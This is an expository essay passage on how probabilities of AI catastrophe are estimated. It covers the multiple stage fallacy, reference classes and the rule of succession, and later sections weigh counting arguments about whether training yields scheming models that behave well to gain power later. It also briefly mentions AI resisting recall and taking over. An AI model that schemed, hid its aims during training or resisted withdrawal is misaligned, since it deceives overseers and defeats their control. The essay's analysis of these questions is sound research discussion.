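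Nate Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, starts from the opposite list, of what must go right for humanity to survive. Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had met people who thought he saw catastrophe as an unlikely outcome that humanity would somehow bring about. He replied that survival is the unlikely outcome, and put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at over 90%.

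He names about fifteen things that have to go right, in three groups. The state of the world has to allow powerful AI to be used safely, which means that a leading developer needs enough time and that governments don't obstruct it. Researchers have to spot every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it, largely without a finished system to study. And the organisation that develops powerful AI first has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, without splitting up or leaking its technology. If there were fifteen independent requirements, each with a probability of one half, the chance of survival would be 1 in 32,768.

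Soares doesn't do that multiplication, and he says some items can make up for others. Very good technical solutions, for instance, might make good teamwork unnecessary. Still, a reader who doubts each of his requirements a little ends up with a high P(doom), whereas slight doubt about each of Carlsmith's premises leads to a low one.

Eli Lifland, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, worried about the same effect in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thought the report's framing might bias Carlsmith and his readers towards low estimates, because it asks how humanity might avoid a catastrophe instead of how humanity would reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

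### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, thinks estimates like Carlsmith's and Adelstein's commit the *multiple stage fallacy*. He described it in 2016 as breaking an event into stages, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them into a small number. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and put each at 50%, which gives the 1/64 from the start of this section. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

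Trump's victory alone doesn't refute Silver's estimate, because 2% events do happen, but there was already a better reason to doubt it in 2015. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, from the research institute NECSI, points out that every candidate faces difficulties, and that Silver's assumption of independent stages leads to inconsistencies. Seventeen major candidates were running. If each had faced six even-odds hurdles, their chances would have added up to 17/64, or 27%, when the total should have been 100% because the party was certain to nominate somebody. The same check applies to AI, since a detailed story of survival also has many steps, and the probabilities of catastrophe and survival have to add up to 100%.

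Yudkowsky blames three habits for making staged estimates too low. The first is estimating each stage without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose six stages on the way to catastrophe all depend on whether AI companies are careless, which has a 50% chance. Each stage has a 90% chance if they are careless and a 10% chance if they are careful. Each stage therefore has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. But the probability that all six happen is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or 26.6%. If the first stage happens, that is evidence that the companies are careless, which raises the chance of the second from 50% to 82%. If the first three happen, the chance of the fourth is about 90%.

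Adelstein and Carlsmith both say that their probabilities are conditional on the earlier stages. Yudkowsky responds to such claims by arguing that people adjust too little when they only imagine those stages happening. That seems plausible but is hard to show in a particular case, because nobody can observe how far someone would have adjusted after a real surprise.

The same mistake can exaggerate the risk. If carefulness made each of six steps towards survival more likely in the same way, survival would also have a chance of 26.6% rather than 1.6%. Soares anticipated this objection and accepts that his requirements are correlated, so survival is more likely than the product of their separate chances. He writes that no list of requirements, however long, can push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks he is unlikely to be wrong about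 that, and cites the American government's response to Covid. His 90% therefore depends much more on a low opinion of human institutions than on the number of things that have to go right.

The second habit is leaving out other routes to the same result. Carlsmith acknowledges this and calls his estimate a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Adelstein's five steps leave out people misusing AI, a risk he puts at about 8%, three times what the steps produce.

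The third is a reluctance to give very high or very low probabilities. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates it in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* by dividing the next century into years. Someone who knows little about 2093 might think a 99% chance of surviving that year is reasonable. Giving the same estimate for each of the hundred years implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century.

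Harms also rearranges Adelstein's own steps. Harms sees no clear line between ordinary training and better methods, and would merge them into one step. Two successive 70% chances of success combine to 91%, so the merger changes nothing for someone who believes both numbers. But someone who saw only the merged step might well have said 70%, which would have raised P(doom) from 2.6% to 8.6%. Harms also divides the near-disaster step into five: the AI has to be scary, people have to notice, they have to band together, they have to win, and they have to ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80% each, the chance of all five is 33%, well below Adelstein's 60%, and P(doom) rises from 2.6% to 4.4%.

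### When stages add information

Calling this a fallacy makes it easy to dismiss any estimate that has stages. Yudkowsky had singled out Jeff Kaufman's many-step estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had looked for other routes and found none nearly as likely. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a trap. One commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

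Carlsmith adds that a single overall guess can have the same problem, since an event may require many things to happen even if nobody lists them. Harms prefers two stages: whether anyone builds superintelligence, and whether it turns out fine if they do. Assigning a probability of one half to each stage gives a 25% chance of catastrophe, but that number is no better supported than 1.6%.

The table compares each person's estimate with the result of assigning a probability of one half to every step. The estimates in the last column cover different periods and outcomes.

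| Division of the question | One half at every step | Own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, three premises | 12.5% | about 5% |
| Cappelen and colleagues, four survival stories | 6.25% | at least 5% |
| Adelstein, five ways out | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Carlsmith, six premises | 1.6% | about 5%, later over 10% |
| Soares, fifteen requirements for survival | 99.997% | over 90% |

Carlsmith appears twice because he restated his argument in three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, to see whether the number of steps was affecting his answer. It stayed at about 5%, while assigning one half to every step gives 1.6% with six premises and 12.5% with three. He had tried to keep the two versions consistent, so their agreement doesn't show that 5% is right, but it illustrates how a person with an opinion has to adjust the probabilities when a step is divided. If Carlsmith split his fifth premise in two, the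 new probabilities would have to multiply to 40%, as 50% and 80% do. A person who gives one half to the whole premise and then one half to each part has changed the answer without learning anything, as in the proof about dividing "no catastrophe" in two.

A stage adds information when people know something about it that they couldn't easily apply to the whole question. Carlsmith's first premise draws on research into the pace of AI progress, and his sixth on what would make a future without human control good or bad. Few people's overall intuition about doom combines the two properly. Separate stages also show where people disagree. Harms thinks it wild to give a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, but he doesn't argue the point very hard. His main disagreement with Adelstein is over whether training makes AI safe and whether governments would react to a scare.

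New evidence is also easier to use when the stages are separate. A reader who now regards Carlsmith's first two premises as settled can set both to 100%, which raises the product from 5.1% to 9.9%. The other four probabilities may also have to change if the evidence that settled the first two bears on how carefully companies build these systems.

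## Which past events should AI be compared with?

Someone who divides an estimate into stages still needs a probability for each stage. A common way to get one is to look up how often similar events have happened before. Forecasters call that frequency a *base rate*, and it depends on which past events count as similar.

In his reply to Cowen on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argued that anyone who relies on a base rate has to justify choosing it over others, and he gave two examples. By his count, people have come up with about a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and humanity has survived all of them, so the base rate for extinction by invention is about 0%. But about a dozen times, an intelligent species has produced a more intelligent successor, as when *Australopithecus* gave rise to *Homo habilis*, and *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Each time, he wrote, the successor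 wiped out its predecessor, so that base rate is about 100%. Superhuman AI would be a major invention and also, loosely speaking, a more intelligent successor. Alexander endorsed neither number.

### The reference class problem

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. A doctor deciding whether to send an Englishman with tuberculosis there could estimate his chance of benefiting as at most 10%, based on the figure for English people, or as 90%, based on the figure for tuberculosis patients.

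The doctor could look for records of English tuberculosis patients who went to Madeira. Hans Reichenbach, the German philosopher who gave the *reference class problem* its name, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But narrower classes contain fewer cases, and a doctor who keeps adding details about the patient ends up with a class that contains only that patient. For AI, the narrowest class is civilisations that have built superhuman AI, and we haven't observed any.

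The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that this problem isn't limited to people who define probability as a frequency. Laplace's definition requires choosing which equally possible cases to count. If probability is a physical tendency, as some philosophers think, we have to specify which features of the situation produce it. The problem also arises for people who treat probability as credence. If credences only have to be consistent with one another, then 1% and 99% are equally acceptable for an AI catastrophe. If they should also follow known frequencies, we again have to choose a class. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) accepts Hájek's conclusion and argues that the real difficulty is understanding which objective facts should constrain credences.

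Insurers can tolerate the reference class problem partly because they make so many predictions. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can minimise the problem across many simultaneous predictions but can't solve it for any individual one. The tools therefore wouldn't solve it for the prediction about AI catastrophe, which is an individual one.

### The rule of succession

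Even after choosing a class, we can't use its raw frequency as a probability. Someone who has seen the sun rise three times shouldn't be certain that it will rise a fourth time. Laplace's solution was the *rule of succession*. After s successes in n trials, it sets the probability that the next trial succeeds at (s + 1)/(n + 2). A "success" is whatever outcome we are counting, even a catastrophe.

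The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and starts from a uniform prior on p. To derive it, we mark p at a random point on a line from 0 to 1. For each trial, we mark another random point and count a success if it lands to the left of p, which happens with probability p. After n trials, the n + 1 points divide the line into n + 2 gaps. If s trials succeeded, s points lie to the left of p, so s + 1 of the gaps do too. We know the order of the points but not their positions, so the next point is equally likely to land in any gap. The probability that it lands to the left of p is therefore (s + 1)/(n + 2).

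Calculus gives the same answer. The probability of one particular sequence of n trials with s successes is pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ, and the average of p, weighted by that expression, is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

For Alexander's inventions, with no catastrophes in 100 trials, the rule gives 1/102, or about 1%. For his successor species, with twelve catastrophes in twelve trials, it gives 13/14, or about 93%. With no trials, it gives 1/2, the fifty-fifty answer. The commenter who put the base rate for doom "around .5", because no species had ever designed something smarter than itself, had in effect applied the rule to a class with no trials.

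The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations. These two imaginary observations are the ignorance prior. For the inventions, the whole 1% comes from the imaginary catastrophe. Another common ignorance prior, the Jeffreys prior, adds half a success and half a failure instead. The choice between them matters most when there are few cases.

| Cases in the class | Raw frequency | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
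|---|---|---|---|
| None | undefined | 50% | 50% |
| 1 catastrophe in 1 trial | 100% | 66.7% | 75% |
| 12 catastrophes in 12 trials | 100% | 92.9% | 96.2% |
| 0 catastrophes in 100 trials | 0% | 0.98% | 0.50% |

The number of trials is also a choice. Counting only ten major inventions gives 1/12, or 8.3%, and counting a thousand gives 0.1%. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) applied the Jeffreys prior to inventions that might have looked threatening in advance, counting them both individually and by category. His estimates of the chance that such an invention causes extinction within fifty years range from 0.6% to 6.3%. No invention has caused extinction, so the tenfold difference comes from how he counts the inventions, which is partition dependence applied to past events instead of future ones.

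After 100 safe inventions, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 101/201 that the next hundred are all safe, and so about a 50% chance that at least one of them kills everyone. Over an unlimited number of further inventions, that chance approaches 100%. This is because the rule's uniform prior assigns zero probability to p being exactly zero, so no record of safety, however long, can support the belief that inventions never kill everyone. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) uses Laplace's rule to illustrate this "confirmation problem".

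### Did each human species wipe out the last?

Alexander's 93% depends on his count of twelve out of twelve, which needs checking. All the earlier species he has in mind are extinct, but so are more than 99% of all species that have ever existed, according to *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). Most of those species had no cleverer descendants that could have wiped them out. The same paper cites a median lifespan of about 620,000 years for hominin species (those on our side of the split from chimpanzees), or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. A typical hominin species from two million years ago would therefore probably be extinct by now whatever its successors had done.

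The early steps in Alexander's sequence don't look much like conquests. Fossils from around Lake Turkana in Kenya suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* shared the region for several hundred thousand years. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. And if a whole population gradually evolved into the next species, the older species disappeared without being wiped out.

There is a better case that our own species caused extinctions through violence or competition. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our lineage probably drove some other hominins to extinction, and cite research on competition with the Neanderthals. But even the Neanderthals left some DNA in people alive today.

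A fair count would therefore contain a few probable replacements and many unknowns. If the successor was responsible in three of the twelve cases, the rule of succession gives 4/14, or 29%, instead of 93%. The figure of twelve also depends on how palaeontologists sort fossils into species, which they dispute. *Homo sapiens* is the only hominin left, so anyone who counts will find that every predecessor has disappeared, whatever the cause.

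Freitas-Groff used a broader class, which covers what happens to other animals when a more capable species arrives. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals, such as mammoths) went extinct shortly after humans arrived. But there are eight living species of great ape, and as far as he could tell the other seven haven't caused any extinctions. The share falls to about 6% when averaged over all eight, and to 0.1% when averaged over about 450 primate species. Someone who thinks AI would resemble humans more than lemurs will prefer the 50% figure, but they need an argument about intelligence to justify that choice, since all three figures are based on the same extinctions.

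### Humanity's own survival record

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead use how long humanity has survived to put an upper bound on the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. If the yearly chance of extinction is a constant μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance had been 1 in 14,000, the probability of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so they rule out anything higher. At 1 in 87,000, the probability of surviving would have been about one in ten, so the true yearly chance is probably lower still. Over 75 years, a yearly chance of 1 in 87,000 adds up to a less than 0.1% chance of extinction.

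These are upper bounds, not estimates, and they don't need an ignorance prior. If we apply the rule of succession anyway, the record is long enough that the prior hardly matters. Counting 200,000 safe years or 2,000 safe centuries gives the same chance of extinction in the next century, about 0.05%.

The bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Our ancestors survived volcanoes but never faced nuclear weapons or AI, so their survival isn't evidence of how dangerous those are. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the lower of those odds would imply a risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times their most cautious upper bound for natural risks. They call the evidence on man-made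 risks far more speculative, but think those risks are probably greater than the natural ones.

Another objection is that a species can't observe its own extinction. Everyone who studies the record belongs to a species that has survived so far, however dangerous its past was. If it always took exactly 200,000 years to develop the ability to date fossils, anyone able to date them would find that their species had survived at least 200,000 years, and this would not be evidence of safety.

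Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this bias could matter. When they assumed that the ability to make scientific observations arises by chance, in a single step with a constant probability each year, their bounds weakened by less than a factor of two. In a very dangerous world, most species that survived long enough to study their past would have developed science early and would find a short record behind them, whereas humans find a long one. That long record stops being evidence of low risk only in models where early science is almost impossible, which the researchers consider implausible. They also checked their bounds against how long mammal species and other hominins lasted, which has little to do with whether humans are around to study them.

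The same objection may be harder to answer for Alexander's hundred inventions. Until someone has invented writing, electricity and computers, nobody can ask whether AI will kill everyone, so a long list of survived inventions is close to a precondition for the question, much like the fixed 200,000 years that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rejected for fossils.

### Reference class tennis

Alexander called trading base rates like these "reference class tennis", a game said to be best avoided. The name comes from a long disagreement between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about forecasting from similar past cases, known as taking the *outside view*. An experiment described in *Inside/Outside View* shows why the method appeals. Students who visualised how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a control group expected to finish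 four days before. Both groups finished three days before.

Hanson argued that technology forecasts should also start from a class of similar cases. Yudkowsky replied in an email, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), that the method needs cases that are close to independent draws from the same process, and that no past situation is similar enough to AI. He thought people tend to choose an analogy after deciding what the result should be.

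In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to choose a reference class, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human design in a world shaped by evolution. Both transformed the world, and he concluded that anyone who predicts more of the same will look far too conservative. But two cases don't support much confidence. After two upheavals in two trials, the rule of succession gives a 3/4 chance of a third, but it gets that figure by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the two real cases.

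Freitas-Groff thinks critics make too much of the tennis problem. He argues that some reference classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them shows which comparison a person needs to reach a high or low number. His classes give a probability of human extinction from superhuman AI by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The highest values come mainly from the effect of humans on other animals. Most of his classes don't support a chance of extinction above one half.

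### A worked attempt to combine several classes

The most detailed attempt to build a prior from several reference classes is about when advanced AI will arrive, not whether it will cause a catastrophe. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) estimates the chance that someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. It defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. The estimate is the one a person would make if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and knew only how much effort had gone into the field each year and that nobody had yet succeeded.

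Davidson started with the rule of succession. By 2020, 64 years of research had failed to produce AGI, so the rule put the chance of success in the next year at 1/66 and the chance of success by 2036 at 20%. But the same rule, applied when the field was founded in 1956, gives a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%. Davidson thought these figures contradicted the commonsense knowledge that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

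He therefore replaced the initial 1/2 with a lower probability, which he based on four reference classes:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** Davidson listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Allowing for the failures missing from such a list, he got a yearly chance of about 1/300.
- **Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020.** If each had a high yearly chance, several would arrive every decade, which he didn't expect. This suggested a chance below 1/100.
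- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** He assumed that history contained two. This suggested a chance below 1/130.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** About 1 in 170 unsolved ones gets solved in a given year.

The conjectures had the best data, but Davidson considered them the least informative because proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI. He gave the most weight to the ambitious technologies and used his judgment to combine the four comparisons into a starting chance of about 1/300.

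When the starting chance is lower, failures reduce it by a smaller proportion. If the starting chance is 1/N, and Davidson keeps one imaginary success, the yearly chance after n failures is 1/(N + n). With N = 2, 64 failures reduce it from 1/2 to 1/66. With N = 300, they reduce it only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who expected the project to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. This gives a chance of about 4% that AGI arrives by 2036. Davidson also tried counting researchers' working years and computing power instead of calendar years. His overall estimate was about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

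He called the result a *semi-informative prior*. It no longer depends much on whether time is counted in months or years, because he sets the starting chance to fit a judgment about a whole period, such as a 10% chance of success within twenty years. But it depends heavily on that judgment, and Davidson describes all four of his arguments as fairly weak. The method also leaves out how capable AI systems have become, so anyone who has used a recent one has a good deal of evidence that Davidson's isolated observer lacks.

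### The case against using any class

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no reference class is good enough for AI extinction. They accept that choosing a class always involves intuition, so AI extinction differs from other risks only in degree. An insurer's estimate of someone's risk of a car accident might vary by 20% depending on the data it uses. Freitas-Groff's highest estimate for AI is more than 1,600 times his lowest, which supports their argument.

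A good theory can make up for missing cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones happen and how much damage they would do. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI. Forecasts of AI catastrophe therefore rest on personal judgment, and the two argue that a forecaster's track record can't show whether to trust that judgment. Suppose one forecaster reports the true probability of every event, and a second does the same except that she never reports less than 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, but under a standard scoring rule it would take around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of her scoring worse than the first.

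They conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities and should instead choose measures that make sense across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. But they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

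This is the best reply to them, because it uses only their own premises. Ezra Karger, who studies forecasting, makes a related point in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says that people who make decisions about complex subjects rely on forecasts whether or not they write them down, and that a stated number is easier to argue about. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the estimate behind the restriction. That principle is reasonable for governments, but it doesn't help someone decide what to believe.

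### Shared causes

Narayanan and Kapoor also offer a test for choosing between classes. They write that a forecast is accurate to the extent that the process behind the new event resembles the process behind the past ones. Past house fires are a good class for an insurer because next year's fires will have the same causes, such as faulty wiring and unattended pans.

By this test, "major inventions" is a poor reference class for AI. Ploughs and telescopes are major inventions, but neither could have killed everyone, so their safety record is no evidence about something that might. If only ten of Alexander's hundred inventions could have caused extinction, the other ninety don't count as trials, and the rule of succession gives a probability of 1/12 instead of 1/102.

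The arrival of a more capable species is more like what people fear from AI. Freitas-Groff concedes that disease, hunting and over-harvesting might be irrelevant to AI, but treats them all as ways a species expands without regard for its neighbours. An AI that took over resources people need would be doing the same. However, people design and train AI systems, while the animals that humans displaced had no such control over human evolution. Whether that difference matters depends on how well training works, which can't be determined from the fossil record.

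The events in a class may also share causes with only one stage of a catastrophe. Freitas-Groff, for example, includes the rate at which manufacturers recall cars and drugs. That rate offers some guidance on how often companies sell products with serious defects, but little on whether people could withdraw a dangerous AI system, since cars and drugs don't resist being recalled the way an AI system might.

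## Does it matter that most possible AI goals would be bad for us?

No past case is much like superhuman AI, so some people reason instead about all the AIs that could exist. An AI could in principle have almost any goal, from making paperclips to covering the Moon in mirrors. If it were powerful enough to pursue its goal without regard for people, few goals would allow humans to survive. If a fraction f of all possible goals is compatible with human survival, and each goal is equally likely, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − f. If one goal in a million is safe, the probability is 99.9999%.

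The *counting argument* starts from the claim that most possible AI goals would be bad for us and infers that an AI will probably have a bad one. It applies the principle of indifference to a very long list of possible goals, while the fifty-fifty argument applies it to only two possibilities.

The blogger SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, traces Yudkowsky's near-certainty about doom to a count of this kind. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote about the space of all minds that a trillion bits or fewer could specify. A space that large surely contains hostile minds, but to conclude that we will probably get one, we have to assume something like a random draw. Gyges compares the argument to the creationist claim that a working protein is as unlikely as a tornado assembling a Boeing 747. Both are calculations of the odds of getting everything right in one go. But evolution keeps what worked in the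 last generation and varies it, and AI developers also work in steps from systems they already have.

The crudest version of this argument fails because nobody builds AI by picking minds at random. A more careful version counts only the AIs that would do well in training.

### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

Developers usually train a neural network with gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps that improve its score on training tasks. An AI that behaves well throughout training may want what its developers want, or it may be *scheming*, which means behaving well in training in order to pursue other aims later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses a narrower definition, in which the AI understands its training process and performs well so that it or other AIs can gain power.

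Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that scores well without scheming must be aiming for gold coins, the reward itself, or something that nearly always goes with gold coins. A schemer could be aiming for paperclips or staples, as long as it works out that collecting coins now will help it reach that goal later. Many more possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the *strict counting argument*.

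He doesn't rely on it, because training may not treat all the possibilities equally. People can build cars even though almost every arrangement of car parts fails to make one. He imagines that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals, or about 10³⁰, for every non-schemer goal. If each step of training can halve the remaining possibilities, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a very large training run may have more than a million. But training will only move away from schemers if scheming makes them do worse in some way.

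Carlsmith also compares training to a man called Bob choosing where to eat. Suppose there are ten Chinese restaurants near Bob for every Mexican one, and we don't know which food he likes. Spreading credence evenly over restaurants gives a 10/11 chance that he ate Chinese food, while spreading it evenly over the two cuisines gives 1/2. Carlsmith is drawn towards the second answer, though he doesn't think the number of restaurants is irrelevant.

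Carlsmith therefore relies on what he calls the *hazy counting argument*. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still score well, so we should give scheming substantial weight unless we have a strong reason to think training avoids it. He admits that the argument is "unprincipled and informal", and wonders whether it persuades him partly because the people around him take scheming seriously.

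He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and was trained by ordinary methods. He sorts high-scoring models into four classes, one of which is schemers, so spreading probability evenly over the classes would also give 25%, though he doesn't derive his estimate that way. Spreading it evenly over individual goals would give nearly 100%, so the hazy argument depends on how the possibilities are divided, just as the arguments about decades and kinds of survival do.

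### The same argument about overfitting

In February 2024, AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which starts with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false.

A network *overfits* when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. To succeed on new examples, it has to compute a fairly specific function, but an overfitting network can do anything outside the training set. There are many more ways to overfit than to generalise, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a network that overfits. People once took this worry seriously. Belrose and Pope cite a 2006 textbook's example of curve fitting, in which infinitely many complicated curves pass through all the data points, but almost all of them predict new points terribly.

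They work through a case from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), in which researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, possible problems, and 19,999 possible answers. By Belrose and Pope's account, the training set had 992 problems. A function that gets those right can give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008 problems, so there are 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 such functions, a number with more than 430 million digits.

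If we draw one of these functions at random, with each equally likely, it has a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right on any new problem, so on average it will solve about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million. Belrose and Pope report that the share of functions that solve more than half is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Using logarithms, it comes to roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000. But real networks learn to solve sums they haven't seen. The count also implies that wider networks should generalise worse, since they can represent more functions, but in practice they usually generalise better.

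Huang, Emam and colleagues showed in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) that neural networks can represent bad functions, which fit the training data but fail on new data. They trained one network to read house numbers in photographs, and "poisoned" another by also rewarding it for wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both read every training image correctly. On new images, the ordinary network was right 97.1% of the time and the poisoned one 28.2%. In a simpler task, they found bad networks close to every point they checked along the path that ordinary training took. This suggests that ordinary training avoids bad solutions even though they are plentiful and nearby.

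### Are goals the right thing to count?

Belrose and Pope blame the failure on the principle of indifference. They argue that the principle works for coins and dice only because people design them to land on each side equally often, and that elsewhere it leads to contradictions such as Bertrand's paradox.

Someone might still defend indifference about goals while rejecting it for behaviour. The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes applying the principle of indifference only to basic quantities, the ones that explain the others. Suppose an AI stored its goal in a separate slot and would pursue whatever goal the slot contained. The goal would then explain the behaviour, so we could spread our credence over goals without also spreading it over everything a network might do, and the parallel with overfitting would no longer hold.

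Belrose and Pope reply that AIs are unlikely to work like this, because keeping a general-purpose goal slot is inefficient and a network does better by specialising. They think training produces a collection of habits suited to particular situations, and that a "goal" is people's summary of those habits. Even an explicit objective inside a system may be a poor guide to what the system does. They imagine a hospital's AI planner that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Given enough plans, it might choose one in which the staff clean the room constantly and never operate. It wouldn't blackmail the hospital's administrator, because blackmail didn't separate the safe plans from the risky ones in the classifier's training data.

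The hospital example makes one kind of scheming look far-fetched, but it describes a system that only ranks plans. Carlsmith answered that when someone buys a flight to New York because they want to go there, the goal does explain the purchase. If AIs come to plan the way people do, their goals will explain their behaviour in the same sense. Whether they will depends on how future systems work, and neither side can settle that by reflecting on the word "goal".

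### Can a bad argument justify 0.1%?

Belrose and Pope conclude that we should give a credence of "perhaps 0.1% or less" to scheming emerging spontaneously in future AI systems. Their objections to counting arguments can't support that number, because when an argument fails, we should go back to the credence we would have had without it, which could be high or low.

Someone might otherwise think there is a 25% chance that training produces schemers. To lower that to 0.1%, they need evidence that is 333 times as likely if training doesn't produce schemers as if it does. For someone who starts at 1%, the ratio is about ten. Showing that the counting argument is invalid provides no such evidence, so both should keep their estimates.

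Belrose and Pope briefly offer some positive evidence. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. They also argue that scheming requires chains of reasoning that would be hard to implement in a deep network, which they see as made up of shallow ones. Systems that reason at length in writing have since weakened this second argument. Together, the two arguments might justify a modest reduction, but probably not one by a factor of several hundred.

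The rest has to come from a low prior probability of scheming. Defending that prior by saying that scheming is a very specific prediction, and that most such predictions are false, would also rely on a counting argument.

### What should we have expected beforehand?

In reply, Carlsmith accepted much of the overfitting parallel. He wrote that if we had known nothing about what training favours, it would have been reasonable to give overfitting a hefty probability, even though that estimate would have turned out to be wrong.

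Suppose Bob's city has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that he went golfing. Guessing the cinema was not an error in reasoning, and Carlsmith doubts that people who guessed it should now abandon their guess that Bob ate at one of the city's thousand Chinese restaurants.

But Bob made only one choice, whereas networks have generalised on a huge variety of tasks. If Bob had passed over the most numerous option hundreds of times, we would stop using the number of options to predict him and try to find out what he likes. Carlsmith's reply is stronger on this point. To use the success of neural networks as evidence against scheming, a critic has to name something training favours that generalising networks have and schemers lack. Consistency doesn't qualify, because a schemer can pursue the same aim during training and after it.

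Carlsmith also asked what Belrose and Pope would replace indifference with. If one of the thousand people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, it is tempting to give one resident, Mortimer P. Snodgrass, a probability of about 1 in 1,000 of being the murderer, even though nobody chose the murderer at random.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger instead objected that the overfitting argument counts each function once, when it should count the programs that compute it. Many programs can compute the same function, and a simple function has far more of them than a complicated one.

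An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether we count functions or programs. Suppose the training data lie on a straight line, and every program is exactly 100 bits long. The instructions for the line take 20 bits. The other 80 can be anything, because the program never uses them, so 2⁸⁰ programs produce the line. Memorising the data points takes 60 bits, and the other 40 determine what the program does on new data. That makes 2⁴⁰ memorising programs, each computing a different function. Memorising functions therefore outnumber the line by 2⁴⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one, but programs that produce the line outnumber memorising programs by 2⁸⁰ to 2⁴⁰, which is also about a trillion to one.

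In a neural network, the counterpart of a program is a particular setting of the parameters. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimates what would happen if someone picked settings at random until one got every training example right. It uses small networks that read handwritten digits, a task where guessing is right 10% of the time.

| Training images | Random setting that fits them | Gradient descent |
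|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% of new digits correct | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The table gives the results for their basic network. With 600 images, a random setting achieved most of gradient descent's improvement over guessing. Across several networks and two sets of images, the gap usually shrank as the training data grew. These networks were tiny and each parameter could take only two values, so the result may not carry over to large models. Still, counting parameter settings gave a much better prediction than counting functions, which would have implied performance no better than guessing.

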